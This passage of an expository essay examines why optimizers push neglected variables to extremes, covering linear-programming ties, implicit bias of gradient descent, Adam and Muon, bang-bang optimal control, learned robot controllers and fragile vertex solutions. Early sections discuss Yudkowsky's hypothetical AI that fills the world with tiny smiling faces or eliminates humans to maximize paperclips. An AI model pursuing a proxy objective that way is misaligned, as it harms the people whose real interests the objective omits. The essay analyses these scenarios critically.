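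With a million litres of material, the AI could make 200,000 faces of five litres each, or a trillion faces of one cubic millimetre each. Halving the volume of each face always doubles the number, so the AI gains by making the faces smaller, down to the smallest thing that still counts as a smiling face.

Hibbard, whose proposal prompted the example, at first rejected it. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes, he argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognize faces better than humans do, and tiny molecular pictures will not fool it. If Hibbard was right, the minimum size would be much larger, but the AI would still do best with the smallest faces that its recognizer accepts. It might fill the world with the smallest possible smiling people and give each as few resources as it could, which isn't what Hibbard wanted either.

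The example also assumes that the AI can choose the size of the faces and that material limits their number. Neither is true of a weak system that makes people smile by telling them jokes. The faces already exist at a fixed size, and the system is limited by how funny it is. Yudkowsky expects the AI's behaviour to look fine while it can only make people happy in ordinary ways, and to change when it becomes capable of making tiny faces. He calls this the context change problem.

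Yudkowsky also claims that the universe with the most paperclips contains no humans. This follows from the conditions if matter limits the number of paperclips and humans contribute less to paperclip production than the matter and energy they use would. Both assumptions are plausible for an AI powerful enough to do without human help.

His claim that maximizing human safety would drive freedom to zero is less convincing. It holds only if every bit of freedom reduces safety, but people also use their freedom to leave dangerous buildings and report faulty equipment. The safest amount of freedom may be above zero, although it could be much less than people want.

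### Side effects

Nothing keeps an undetermined variable away from an extreme, even though nothing pushes it towards one. Suppose w is the share of the factory's waste water that goes into a river instead of a sewer, and that both cost the same. Output is 10 whether the factory sends all of its waste to the river or none, so every value of w is equally good for the objective, including w = 1, which kills the fish. The value the factory ends up with depends on the algorithm. A rule against using the river would not reduce output, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

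Other ignored variables change because they are by-products of something that improves the objective. The salt in Dantzig's bouillon cubes, for example, used up nothing scarce and had a shadow price of zero, so neither adding nor avoiding it would have improved the objective.

Mathematically, even the dangerous amount of salt in the menu's 200 bouillon cubes was an interior value, meaning it was not at a limit, because the problem set no upper limit on salt.

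## Which of several equally good solutions does an algorithm return?

When every value of a variable is equally good for the objective, as with the share of the factory's waste water that goes into the river, the value in the solution depends on the algorithm. It may be at an extreme, in the middle, or wherever the variable started.

### How common are ties?

Ties are common because a few variables usually dominate the objective, as in the staffing example in Gurobi's *Multiple optimal solutions*. In *An exploratory computational analysis of dual degeneracy in mixed-integer programming*, Gamrath, Berthold and Salvagnin (2020) measured how common ties are in 496 problems from public collections, many of which came from users of an online solving service. Some of the variables in these problems must be whole numbers. Solvers begin by dropping that requirement, which leaves a linear program.

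The solver finished 56 of the problems before the researchers could take measurements. In 385 of the other 440 (87.5%), at least one variable at its limit had a net gain of zero, so moving it off the limit would not have made the objective worse. On average, this was true of about 46% of the variables at a limit that the solver had not already fixed there.

Some variables with zero net gain couldn't move because another constraint blocked them. Gamrath and colleagues therefore raised and lowered each whole-number variable as far as it would go while keeping the objective at its best value. Among the problems that needed a long search, half had at least 80% of their zero-net-gain variables free to take more than one value. In about 8% of these problems, none of them could. Public collections may attract unusually hard problems, but the researchers found no correlation between ties and difficulty.

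When a solver returns a plan with many variables at their limits, the objective may not require all of those extreme values. Some of the variables could take moderate values in another plan with the same score.

### The simplex method

Suppose a manager needs five rooms cleaned. Ana cleans one room an hour and Ben cleans two. Both have fixed salaries, so the cost is the same whoever does the work. If Ana works x₁ hours and Ben works x₂, all plans with x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 and no negative hours are equally good. These plans form a line segment from (5, 0), where Ana does everything, to (0, 2.5), where Ben does everything.

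The simplex method always stops at a vertex. The cleaning problem has one equation, so only one cleaner has nonzero hours at a vertex. The method reaches (5, 0) if it sets Ben's hours to zero and (0, 2.5) if it sets Ana's to zero. It then checks whether giving the other cleaner hours would improve the objective. It wouldn't, so the method stops at the first vertex it reaches.

Gamrath and colleagues describe the choice among tied solutions as arbitrary and usually impossible to predict. A strict rule for the order in which variables enter and leave would make it predictable, but solvers rarely use one because it performs worse. A slight change in the software can therefore produce a very different plan. Ana might do all the work one month and none the next, even though the rooms and the cleaners are the same.

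### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method approaches the best solution through the inside of the feasible set. In the textbook version, it adds μ(log x₁ + log x₂) to the objective, a bonus that falls steeply as either variable nears zero. It finds the best plan with this bonus, reduces μ, and repeats from that plan until μ is almost zero.

A very small bonus has almost no effect on choices that matter to the objective, but it decides between tied plans because their objective values are equal. The chosen plan has the largest log x₁ + log x₂, and therefore the largest product x₁x₂. Since x₁ = 5 − 2x₂, the product is 5x₂ − 2x₂², which peaks at x₂ = 1.25. Ana works 2.5 hours and Ben works 1.25, halfway along the segment.

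Many interior-point methods converge to the analytic centre of the set of best solutions, whereas the simplex method ends at a vertex (Güler et al., *Degeneracy in interior point methods*).

The analytic centre depends on how someone writes the problem down. Suppose the manager adds a rule that Ben can work at most 2.5 hours. The rule excludes nothing, because Ben could clean all five rooms in that time. But the method now gives a bonus for staying away from this limit too, and the best plan becomes three hours and 20 minutes for Ana and 50 minutes for Ben. (Solvers often remove redundant rules like this before they start.)

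Many users never see the middle solution. By default, MOSEK's optimization software solves linear problems with an interior-point method and then uses the simplex method to move to a vertex, a step often called crossover. Its manual gives the example of minimizing x + y when x + y must equal 1 and neither variable can be negative, so every allowed solution is optimal. The interior-point method converges to (½, ½), and crossover then returns either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with no guarantee which.

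MOSEK gives practical reasons for preferring a vertex solution. It is often more accurate, the simplex method can reuse it when the problem changes slightly, and it has more zeros, which suits some applications. So when several solutions are equally good, a user who accepts the default settings gets an extreme one partly because extreme solutions are convenient.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from some plan and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. For the cleaners, the loss can be half the squared gap between the number of rooms cleaned and five, or ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)². Ben cleans twice as many rooms per hour as Ana, so each step changes his hours by twice as much as hers.

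With a step size of 0.1 and a start at (0, 0), the first step goes to (0.5, 1), the second to (0.75, 1.5) and the third to (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the distance to (1, 2), so the plan approaches that point.

Giving Ana two more hours and Ben one fewer would leave the number of clean rooms unchanged. Gradient descent never moves in that direction, because doing so wouldn't reduce the loss. As a result, 2x₁ − x₂ keeps its starting value. That value is 0 if the manager starts from (0, 0). If the manager starts from last week's rota, in which Ana worked three hours and Ben none, the value is 6, and gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8).

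The same reasoning works for any least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, which mathematicians call underdetermined. The loss is ½‖Ax − b‖², where A and b hold the coefficients of the equations, and its gradient is Aᵀ(Ax − b). If moving along a direction v leaves the loss unchanged, then Av = 0, and the gradient is at right angles to v. So the whole path from the start x₀ to the end x* is at right angles to every such direction. Any other solution is x* + v for some v of this kind, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

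‖x* + v − x₀‖² = ‖x* − x₀‖² + ‖v‖².

Every other solution is therefore farther from the start than x*, so gradient descent finds the nearest solution. When it starts at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. The sum is 5 for (1, 2), 6.25 for (0, 2.5), about 7.8 for the analytic centre and 25 for (5, 0).

Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, returns yet another solution. It divides each variable's step by the recent size of that variable's gradient, which cancels Ben's advantage over Ana, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula. Their hours rise at the same rate, so if both start at zero, each ends up working an hour and 40 minutes.

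| Algorithm | Ana's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, ending at one vertex | 5 | 0 |
| Simplex, ending at the other vertex | 0 | 2.5 |
| Interior-point, without the final step | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Gradient descent's moderate answers depend partly on its moderate starting points. If it starts from a rota in which Ben works ten hours and Ana none, plain gradient descent ends at (−3, 4), which is impossible because Ana can't work negative hours. A version that resets negative hours to zero ends at (0, 2.5), one of the two vertices.

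A solver that returns a vertex would send either all of the factory's waste water to the river or none of it. An interior-point method without the final step would send half, which might still kill the fish. Gradient descent would leave the share where it started, since the output doesn't depend on it, so a factory that already pollutes the river would keep polluting it.

If a variable has the same value in every optimal solution, the choice of algorithm doesn't affect it. Spending on the factory's park takes money from output, so any algorithm that solves the problem correctly sets the park's budget to zero.

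### Implicit bias in neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to reduce a loss. Many different weight settings can fit the same training data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one the network ends up with. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, define implicit bias as an optimizer's tendency to favour solutions with certain properties even without a penalty that encourages them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats the smallest-norm solution in linear regression as the basic case.

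Classification with the logistic loss is another well-understood case, and the weights do go to extremes. Suppose a model has to sort examples into two classes that a straight line can separate perfectly. The loss for one example is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. The loss is 0.31 when z is 1, 0.0067 when z is 5 and 0.000045 when z is 10, and it never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every example correctly, doubling all the weights reduces the loss, so they grow without limit.

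The weights are "unconstrained" in the textbook sense, like the variables in the GAMS example, but not in Russell's sense, because the loss depends on them.

The growth is also slow. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses an earlier result that under gradient descent the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a billion therefore makes the weights only about one and a half times as large.

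Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class the model picks, so only the direction of the weights matters, because it determines where the dividing line goes. Many lines can classify every training example correctly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin line, which keeps the nearest examples as far away as possible.

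A different optimizer can return a different line. Muon, which has attracted attention for training large language models, treats the weights as a matrix. In its idealized form, it keeps the directions in the gradient matrix but gives them all the same strength. Wu and colleagues give an example with a single training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent makes the first weight twice as large as the second, while idealized Muon makes them equal. Gradient descent and Adam give different results for Ana and Ben in much the same way.

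In practice, Muon approximates the idealized step with five rounds of a faster calculation and adds a constant of 10⁻⁷ to avoid dividing by zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, for linear classification, these two changes make Muon converge to the same line as gradient descent. Removing the constant doesn't reliably restore the idealized result, and can produce a line that matches neither that result nor gradient descent's. But the proof describes the limit of endless training. The practical update behaves like gradient descent only when the gradient is small compared with the constant, and most training runs presumably stop long before that.

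### Deeper networks

The evidence for deep networks is weaker. Lyu and Li proved in 2019, for a broad class of models that includes many deep networks, that any direction on which gradient descent settles meets the first-order conditions for the maximum margin. A solution can meet those conditions without having the maximum margin. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to do machine learning research, reports that Lyu and Li also measured the margin on standard image datasets and found that it kept growing after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training data, as the theory predicts.

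Which solution Adam returns depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Earlier work had shown that if the learning rate falls quickly, Adam maximizes a margin measured relative to the largest weight. Gronich and Vardi study the more common case, where the learning rate stays constant or falls slowly. They prove that for networks with more than two layers and a constant rate, Adam doesn't maximize any standard margin, and that in a simple network the direction it settles on depends on the starting weights. So knowing the data and the loss exactly wouldn't be enough to predict which solution Adam will find.

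Many developers use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that when AdamW converges, the weights meet the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest weight. For a linear classifier whose classes are separable, at least one weight must end exactly at that limit, because otherwise scaling up all the weights would reduce the loss further. This is a corner solution, though the limit could be a moderate number.

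Training a very wide network can change each weight very little. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n weights divided by √n, and training has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent spreads the change evenly, so each weight rises by 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 weights and 0.001 for a million. This is a simple version of the neural tangent kernel limit, in which the starting weights have a particular scale and the average change in a weight goes to zero as the network gets wider. Very wide networks still have an implicit bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) credits Chizat and Bach with proving in 2020 that infinitely wide two-layer networks also maximize a kind of margin.

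### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope used the wide-network result to argue that Russell's claim is largely false for deep learning, because a network's weights mostly don't grow to extreme values. He noted some exceptions, such as the weights in layer normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network), which can grow into the hundreds. He thought intuitions from classical optimization were a poor guide to how deep learning systems think, and offered the weights as a concrete but mostly irrelevant illustration.

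Pope is broadly right about the weights. Gradient descent doesn't change them in directions that don't affect the loss, and even under the logistic loss, where they grow without limit, they grow only logarithmically. His example also refutes any version of the claim that covers every variable an optimizer can change, such as Yudkowsky's statement that *all* unconstrained aspects of a solution tend to go to extremes.

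But Russell was talking about the world that a system acts on, and a system with moderate weights can still make extreme decisions. The first version of the student's planning app, for example, has weights of only 2 for study and 0 for sleep and exercise, but its best plan cuts sleep and exercise as far as the limits allow.

This reply shows only that we shouldn't look for extremes in the weights. Whether sleep or a park goes to an extreme still depends on whether it competes for a scarce resource. The mathematics behind Pope's example also applies to the world when an algorithm adjusts real things step by step. If the manager uses gradient descent to revise last week's rota, the new rota will be the closest one that gets the rooms clean, so Ana's and Ben's hours won't change more than necessary.

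Pope's other argument, which doesn't depend on weights, is that a system produced by optimization need not try to optimize the same thing itself. Training strongly optimized GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to predict text accurately. But if asked to choose its own training data, GPT-3 wouldn't pick the most predictable text, even though that would reduce its loss. Similarly, human brains learn partly by reducing prediction errors, but people don't sit in dark rooms all day to avoid surprises.

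That argument is a good reason not to infer a trained network's behavior from the loss its developers used. It is consistent with Russell's sentence, which is about systems that optimize something, but it narrows the range of AI systems the sentence applies to. For example, a language model that only continues text may not be searching for the best version of anything.

Developers can, however, add a search to a network that doesn't do one itself. If they train a network to predict exam marks and then write a program to find the plan with the highest predicted mark, the program will cut the student's sleep to six hours, no matter how moderate the network's weights are.

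## Why do time-optimal controllers run at full force?

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time, such as how hard to press a car's pedals at each moment of a journey. Its best-known result supports Russell's claim more strongly than the linear programming theorem does. A controller whose only objective is to finish quickly will often run at full force the whole way, even though the objective doesn't include force.

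In an optimal control problem, the state of a system changes over time according to known rules. At each moment, the controller sets a quantity called the control, within limits, to keep a total called the cost as small as possible.

The standard example is a mass that slides without friction, which a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare pictures as a brick on ice. Suppose the brick must move one metre, starting and ending at rest, and its acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s². The state is the brick's position and speed, the control is its acceleration, and the quantity to minimize is the time the trip takes.

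The fastest plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one second and then brake at 1 m/s² for one second. The brick covers half a metre in each second and reaches a top speed of 1 m/s.

Time-optimal controllers run at full force because any other plan is slower. In a trip of T seconds, the brick's speed after t seconds can be at most t, because it started at rest, and at most T − t, because it must still be able to stop in time. On a graph of speed against time, these two limits form a triangle with base T and height T/2. Distance is the area under the graph, so the brick can travel at most T²/4 metres. Travelling one metre therefore takes at least two seconds, and the brick can do it in two seconds only by using full force at every moment, which engineers call bang-bang control.

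### The maximum principle

The triangle argument works only for this kind of trip. The maximum principle, which the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956, applies more generally. It extends the first-order conditions to choices made over time, with multipliers that can change from moment to moment.

For the brick, let p be the price of position, meaning the number of seconds that an extra metre of progress would save, and let q be the price of speed. The maximum principle requires the best control at each moment to maximize a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

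H = p × speed + q × acceleration − 1

The first two terms are the value of the progress and speed the brick is gaining, and the 1 is the penalty for the time passing. Only the middle term depends on the acceleration, so the best acceleration is 1 if q is positive and −1 if q is negative. At each moment the controller solves a linear program with one variable, and the solution is at one end of the allowed range.

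In Liberzon's textbook on optimal control, which uses the same equations for parking a car, p is constant and q changes at a steady rate. So q crosses zero at most once, and the controller switches between full acceleration and full braking at most once. On the one-metre trip, p is 1 and q is 1 − t. At the start, an extra centimetre per second of speed would save about a hundredth of a second. At one second, extra speed would save no time, and after that it would lengthen the trip because the brick has to stop.

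The same reasoning covers any system whose rules of motion and cost are both linear in the control. Liberzon proves that for linear systems with several controls, each with its own limits, every control in the fastest plan is at one of its limits except at a finite number of switching moments. The proof assumes that each control could steer the whole system by itself.

Without that assumption, we can only guarantee that at least one of the fastest plans is bang-bang. Suppose two bricks must finish at the same moment, one after travelling a metre and the other after travelling 25 centimetres. The first brick needs two seconds at full force. The second needs only one, so it could move gently. It could also push forwards at full force for 0.625 seconds, backwards for one second and forwards again for 0.375 seconds, overshooting its target by 14 centimetres on the way. Both plans take two seconds,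 so they are equally fast.

The shape of the limits also matters. If a spacecraft has one thruster that can point in any direction, its possible forces fill a disc rather than a square. The fastest plan still uses the thruster's full force, but the force along any one axis can be moderate, as with the disc in the discussion of linear programs.

### What the fastest plan ignores

The objective in the brick's problem includes only travel time, not energy use, motor wear, or passenger comfort. The fastest plan runs the motor as hard as the limits allow for the whole trip. At the halfway point, the acceleration jumps from 1 to −1, the largest jump possible, which would throw a passenger forwards.

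Suppose the brick may take three seconds and the cost is now the total of the squared acceleration over the trip. Squaring is a reasonable way to represent energy, since the heat lost in an electric motor rises roughly with the square of its force. The part of the Hamiltonian that depends on the acceleration a becomes qa − a², which is largest when a = q/2. The price q still falls in a straight line, so the acceleration does too:

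a = ⅔ × (1 − 2t/3)

The acceleration starts at 0.667 m/s², passes through zero after 1.5 seconds, when the brick is moving at 0.5 m/s, and ends at −0.667 m/s². It doesn't jump in the middle and never reaches its limit.

Because the penalty is squared, doubling the force quadruples it. Each further bit of force therefore adds more penalty than the one before, and the controller stops adding force when the next bit isn't worth it. If the penalty were instead the magnitude of the acceleration, as it would be for a thruster that burns fuel in proportion to its force, each bit of force would add the same amount. The best three-second plan would then be to accelerate at full force for 0.38 seconds, coast for 2.24 seconds, and brake at full force for 0.38 seconds, which engineers call bang-off-bang control.

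| Plan | Time (s) | Highest acceleration (m/s²) | Top speed (m/s) | Fuel (total size of acceleration) | Energy (total squared acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Least fuel in three seconds | 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Least energy in three seconds | 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 |

Adding an ignored variable to the cost therefore doesn't always produce moderate behaviour, because the result also depends on the new term's weight. Suppose the controller can choose how long to take, and its cost is the number of seconds plus w times the total squared acceleration. With w = 2.25, it would choose the smooth three-second plan. With any w below 1, it would start and end the trip at full force, and with w = 0.25 it would be at full force for 60% of the time.

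### Singular arcs

The maximum principle doesn't determine the control when the control's coefficient in the Hamiltonian is zero for a stretch of time rather than just an instant. The Hamiltonian then doesn't depend on the control, so every allowed setting satisfies the maximum condition. Such a stretch is called a singular arc.

Liberzon gives an example that can be pictured as a boat that must travel one unit down a river in the least time. The boat moves downstream at speed 1 − d², where d is its distance from the middle of the river, and steering can change d at any rate from −1 to 1. It must start and finish in the middle. Leaving the middle only slows the boat down, so the best plan is never to steer. The optimal control is therefore zero throughout, in the middle of its range, even though the goal is to minimize travel time.

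Only one plan is fastest, so the steering is determined, unlike the colour of the student's pen. But applying the maximum principle one moment at a time can't identify that plan. A similar problem can arise for a rocket climbing through the air. Full thrust early on may waste fuel fighting drag, so the plan that reaches the greatest height can include a stretch of partial thrust.

### Chattering

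In Fuller's problem, the goal is to minimize the total of the brick's squared distance from the target over the whole trip, instead of the travel time, so large distances count heavily and small ones count very little. The best control is again bang-bang, but Liberzon reports that it switches infinitely many times before the brick comes to rest.

The brick brakes a little later than it would in the fastest plan, overshoots the target, then comes back and overshoots by less on the other side. Liberzon's formula for where the switches happen implies that each interval between them is about a quarter as long as the one before. If the brick starts braking at 1 m/s, the intervals last about 1.24, 0.30, 0.07 seconds and so on, for a total of about 1.64 seconds.

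Some optimal controls switch infinitely many times in a finite period. This is called chattering, and no real motor can do it exactly. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) describes it as not rare and gives examples from astronautics, robotics and economics. *Planar tilting maneuver of a spacecraft* (2015) gives one general cause. Full-force control can't connect directly to certain kinds of singular arc, so the control has to switch faster and faster as it approaches one.

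The gain from chattering can be tiny. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) analyzes a movement with limits on speed and acceleration as well as on the control. The fastest plan chatters and takes 12.6645 units of time, while a plan from an approximate method takes 12.6667, less than 0.02% longer. An engineer who cared at all about wear would choose the slower plan if it switched less.

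### Do learned controllers behave this way?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Engineers had long noticed that simulated robots trained this way tend to push their motors to the limits. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested the extent of this tendency in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*

Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies that includes a running cheetah, a walking dog, a walking humanoid and a pole that a cart has to swing upright. Six of the tasks do not penalize large actions. The usual controller draws each motor's force from a bell curve, so it can choose any force in the range. The researchers replaced it with one that can choose only full force in one direction or the other. They made this swap in four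 learning algorithms and trained each version four times.

The restricted controllers generally did about as well as the ordinary ones, but they scored lower on the pole task that penalizes force, because an upright pole needs only gentle corrections. They also did worse on the pole tasks with one algorithm and on a finger-spinning task with another.

Equal scores show only that the robots didn't need moderate forces. Better evidence for Russell's claim comes from the ordinary controllers, which could choose any force. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, they mostly chose forces at or near the limits. When the pole task penalized force, they swung the pole up at full force and then balanced it with forces close to zero. When Seyde and colleagues trained restricted controllers to imitate ordinary ones, the imitators did well on every task tested except the humanoid.

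These were all simulations, in which gearboxes don't wear out. The robots' bodies also smooth out sudden changes in force, which may be why adding sensor noise and delays didn't hurt the restricted controllers more than the ordinary ones. Seyde and colleagues point out that the same behaviour could damage a real machine. The benchmark's designers had left wear and energy use out of most of the rewards, and the learned controllers didn't limit either.

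Later work put the finding to use. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) matched leading methods with a simpler algorithm that chooses only between the two extremes for each motor. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) starts training with the extremes, which help a robot explore, and adds finer choices later, because coarse choices can hurt performance once the robot has settled into a task. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) adds finer choices only where they seem likely to help, based on its learned estimates.

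### Close to the best without full force

In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) gave a learning algorithm almost the same problem as the brick's, with random starting positions and speeds. The best possible controller averaged 30.3 time steps to reach the target, and the learned one averaged 31.6. Yet the learned controller used at least 90% of full force on only 32% of its steps, and its average force was 69% of the maximum.

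The algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards some randomness, which keeps actions away from the limits. Using slightly less force also adds little time in this problem. A brick that uses 90% of its force takes 2.11 seconds instead of 2 to travel the metre. The exact optimum is always at the limit, but a controller can come within a few per cent of the optimal time while rarely touching the limit.

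Shamass then added a training term that kept pushing the controller towards whichever limit looked better. The controller used at least 90% of full force on 99% of its steps, but reached the target in only 2% of trials. The difficult part of the problem is knowing when to switch, and the added term worked against switching. This is a single study by an independent researcher on a very simple system, but it shows that a controller can use nearly full force almost all the time and still perform very badly.

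How often a learned controller hits its limits also depends on the method that trained it. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of motor commands that exceeded 95% of the maximum in nine simulated tasks. When a humanoid had to get through a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with one method and 92.3% with another, although the task and its limits were the same. On most of the other tasks, the share was between 10% and 40% for both methods.

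Some controllers run at their limits because they were trained poorly. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) found that a learned flight controller got stuck near its limits mainly because it explored too aggressively, for example when each learning step was too large. It then overreacted to small errors, which made the aircraft oscillate. This behavior isn't evidence about what the best controller would do.

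### Adding the missing costs

On real robots, jerky commands are as much of a problem as large ones. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid changes in the control to earn more reward, and that the resulting jitter can make a controller trained in simulation fail on a real robot. The usual remedy for walking robots is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the commands change quickly.

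In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), the reward for a four-legged robot has five terms for walking well and eight penalties, which cover changes in the commands, uneven steps, unwanted body movement, tilting, slipping feet, the force on the feet, the torque in the joints and the acceleration of the joints. The penalty weights range from 5 for tilting to 0.00002 for the force on the feet, although the terms are in different units. Each penalty covers something that an objective based only on walking speed would ignore.

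Penalties on force change behaviour, but they can also hurt performance. When Seyde and colleagues penalized simulated robots for large forces and sudden changes in force, the robots used smaller forces and moved more smoothly. But the quadruped did worse on its original task, and the robots were only slightly better at coping with disturbances. In tasks where rewards were rare, a force penalty stopped the ordinary controllers from learning at all, because they reduced their force and never found the reward. Controllers that could use only full force couldn't reduce it, so they kept moving and solved the tasks.

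The penalty weight is hard to get right. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 on jerky commands for a flying robot that handles objects. The robot learned its task only with the smallest weight, and training still became unstable later. With the larger weights, it moved very smoothly but failed at the task. When the penalty applied only past a threshold, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all worked about equally well.

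The form of the penalty matters too, as it did for the brick. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) penalizes effort by the size of the command, not its square. For a single motor, this is the fuel cost that produced the bang-off-bang plan, so it wouldn't be enough to keep the motor from running at full force. The same reward also penalizes changes in the commands, which discourages sudden switches. But *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that penalizing every change makes a robot too sluggish when it needs to react quickly. It penalizes changes in the rate of change instead, so a robot can still build up force steadily but is penalized for zigzagging.

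## How easily do corner solutions fail when the data are slightly wrong?

A controller that runs at full force has no spare force to correct errors. If the brick's brakes are 1% weaker than the controller assumes, the two-second plan overshoots the target by about 5 millimetres, because the brick is already braking as hard as it can. On the smooth three-second plan, the controller could brake a little harder and stop in the right place.

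Vertex solutions of linear programs have the same weakness. At a vertex, the binding constraints fix the value of every variable. An error in a price can make the solution jump to another vertex, and an error in a constraint can make the plan impossible.

### Wrong prices

The baker's plan of three trays of bread and one of cake stops being the best once a tray of cake sells for more than three times as much as a tray of bread. If cake sells for 2.9 times as much, the plan earns 5.9 times the price of a tray of bread, while two trays of cake and no bread earn 5.8. If cake sells for 3.1 times as much, the first plan earns 6.1 and the second 6.2. This 7% rise in the price of cake therefore cuts bread from three trays to none.

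The jump makes little difference to the baker's income. A baker who kept the old plan after the price rise would lose 0.1 out of 6.2, or less than 2%. But anyone who relied on the bread gets none, and the objective doesn't include that loss.

With diminishing returns, the best plan changes gradually as the data change. If y trays of cake bring in y(2 − y), the best amount is one tray. If the 2 should have been 2.1, the best amount is 1.05 trays.

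### Wrong constraints

Suppose a tray of cake needs 3.1 packets of butter, not 3. The plan of three trays of bread and one of cake then needs 6.1 packets, but the baker has only six. Because the plan uses all the butter, it fails if the baker has underestimated the butter needed by any amount. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the plan fails half the time. With ten binding constraints and independent errors in each, the plan would meet all ten only once in 1,024 cases.

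A vertex can also move a long way when the lines that meet there are nearly parallel. The lines x + y = 4 and x + 1.01y = 4.01 meet at x = 3, y = 1. Replacing 4.01 with 4.02 moves the intersection to x = 2, y = 2, so a change of about 0.25% doubles y. The condition number measures this sensitivity. According to Gurobi, a condition number of 10ᵏ is commonly taken to mean that the solution may lose up to k digits of accuracy. For these two lines it is about 400, so the solution may lose two to three digits.

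### The NETLIB study

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that includes many real applications. Their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), explains that they treated the coefficients in equations as exact. In the other constraints, they treated simple numbers such as 1 or 0.25 as exact, but assumed that a coefficient like 8.598819 was a measurement or an estimate, and so slightly wrong.

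Researchers solved 90 optimization problems with a commercial solver, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the original solutions still met the constraints. In 13 of the problems, the solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) report in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13 and reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4.

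PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.4. In the solver's solution, one variable contributes about 104,958 to this sum and seven others subtract about 104,935, so the sum is exactly what the constraint requires. The variable that contributes has a coefficient of 1, which the researchers took to be exact. If the other seven coefficients are each 0.1% too small, the amount subtracted rises by 105, which is about 450% of the requirement. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated this constraint half the time, and by more than 150% of the requirement in 18% of cases. (The 2002 survey gives the 450% figure for errors of 0.01%, but this must be a slip, because errors that small could add only about 10.5 to the amount subtracted. The 210,000% violation must therefore come from a different constraint.)

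These percentages can make the problem look worse than it is. A shortfall of 105 is large compared with a requirement of 23.4 but tiny compared with the quantities on each side. Whether it matters depends on what the constraint represents. The rule for identifying uncertain coefficients was a guess, though a sensible one. In 77 of the 90 problems, no violation exceeded 50%, so severe fragility was common but far from universal.

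Larger errors affect more problems. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2017) reports that 27 of the 90 solutions severely violated at least one constraint when the coefficients could be wrong by 1%. *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library* (Keil and Jansson, 2006) cites a finding by Ordóñez and Freund that 71% of the NETLIB problems are ill-conditioned, which roughly means that a very small change in the data can leave a problem with no feasible plan or no finite best score.

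### An antenna with enormous weights

An antenna design in the 2002 survey shows how an optimizer can create fragility that the problem doesn't require. The antenna consists of 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify the signal from each. Its response must be between 0.9 and 1 within 13 degrees of straight up, and the goal is to minimize the largest response at elevations below 70 degrees. This is a linear program with 40 weights, and its best solution keeps that largest response to only 0.018.

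No real amplifier matches its specification exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights. In 100 simulations, the unwanted response was between 97 and 536, which would make the antenna useless.

Errors this small can do so much damage only if the weights are enormous. No ring's response can exceed about 3.14 before amplification, so an error of 536 requires weights whose sizes add up to more than 170,000. The rings' huge contributions almost cancel, leaving a response of at most 1. Neither the objective nor any constraint limited the size of the weights, so the optimizer used enormous ones to make the unwanted response slightly smaller. This ordinary engineering problem is good evidence for Russell's claim.

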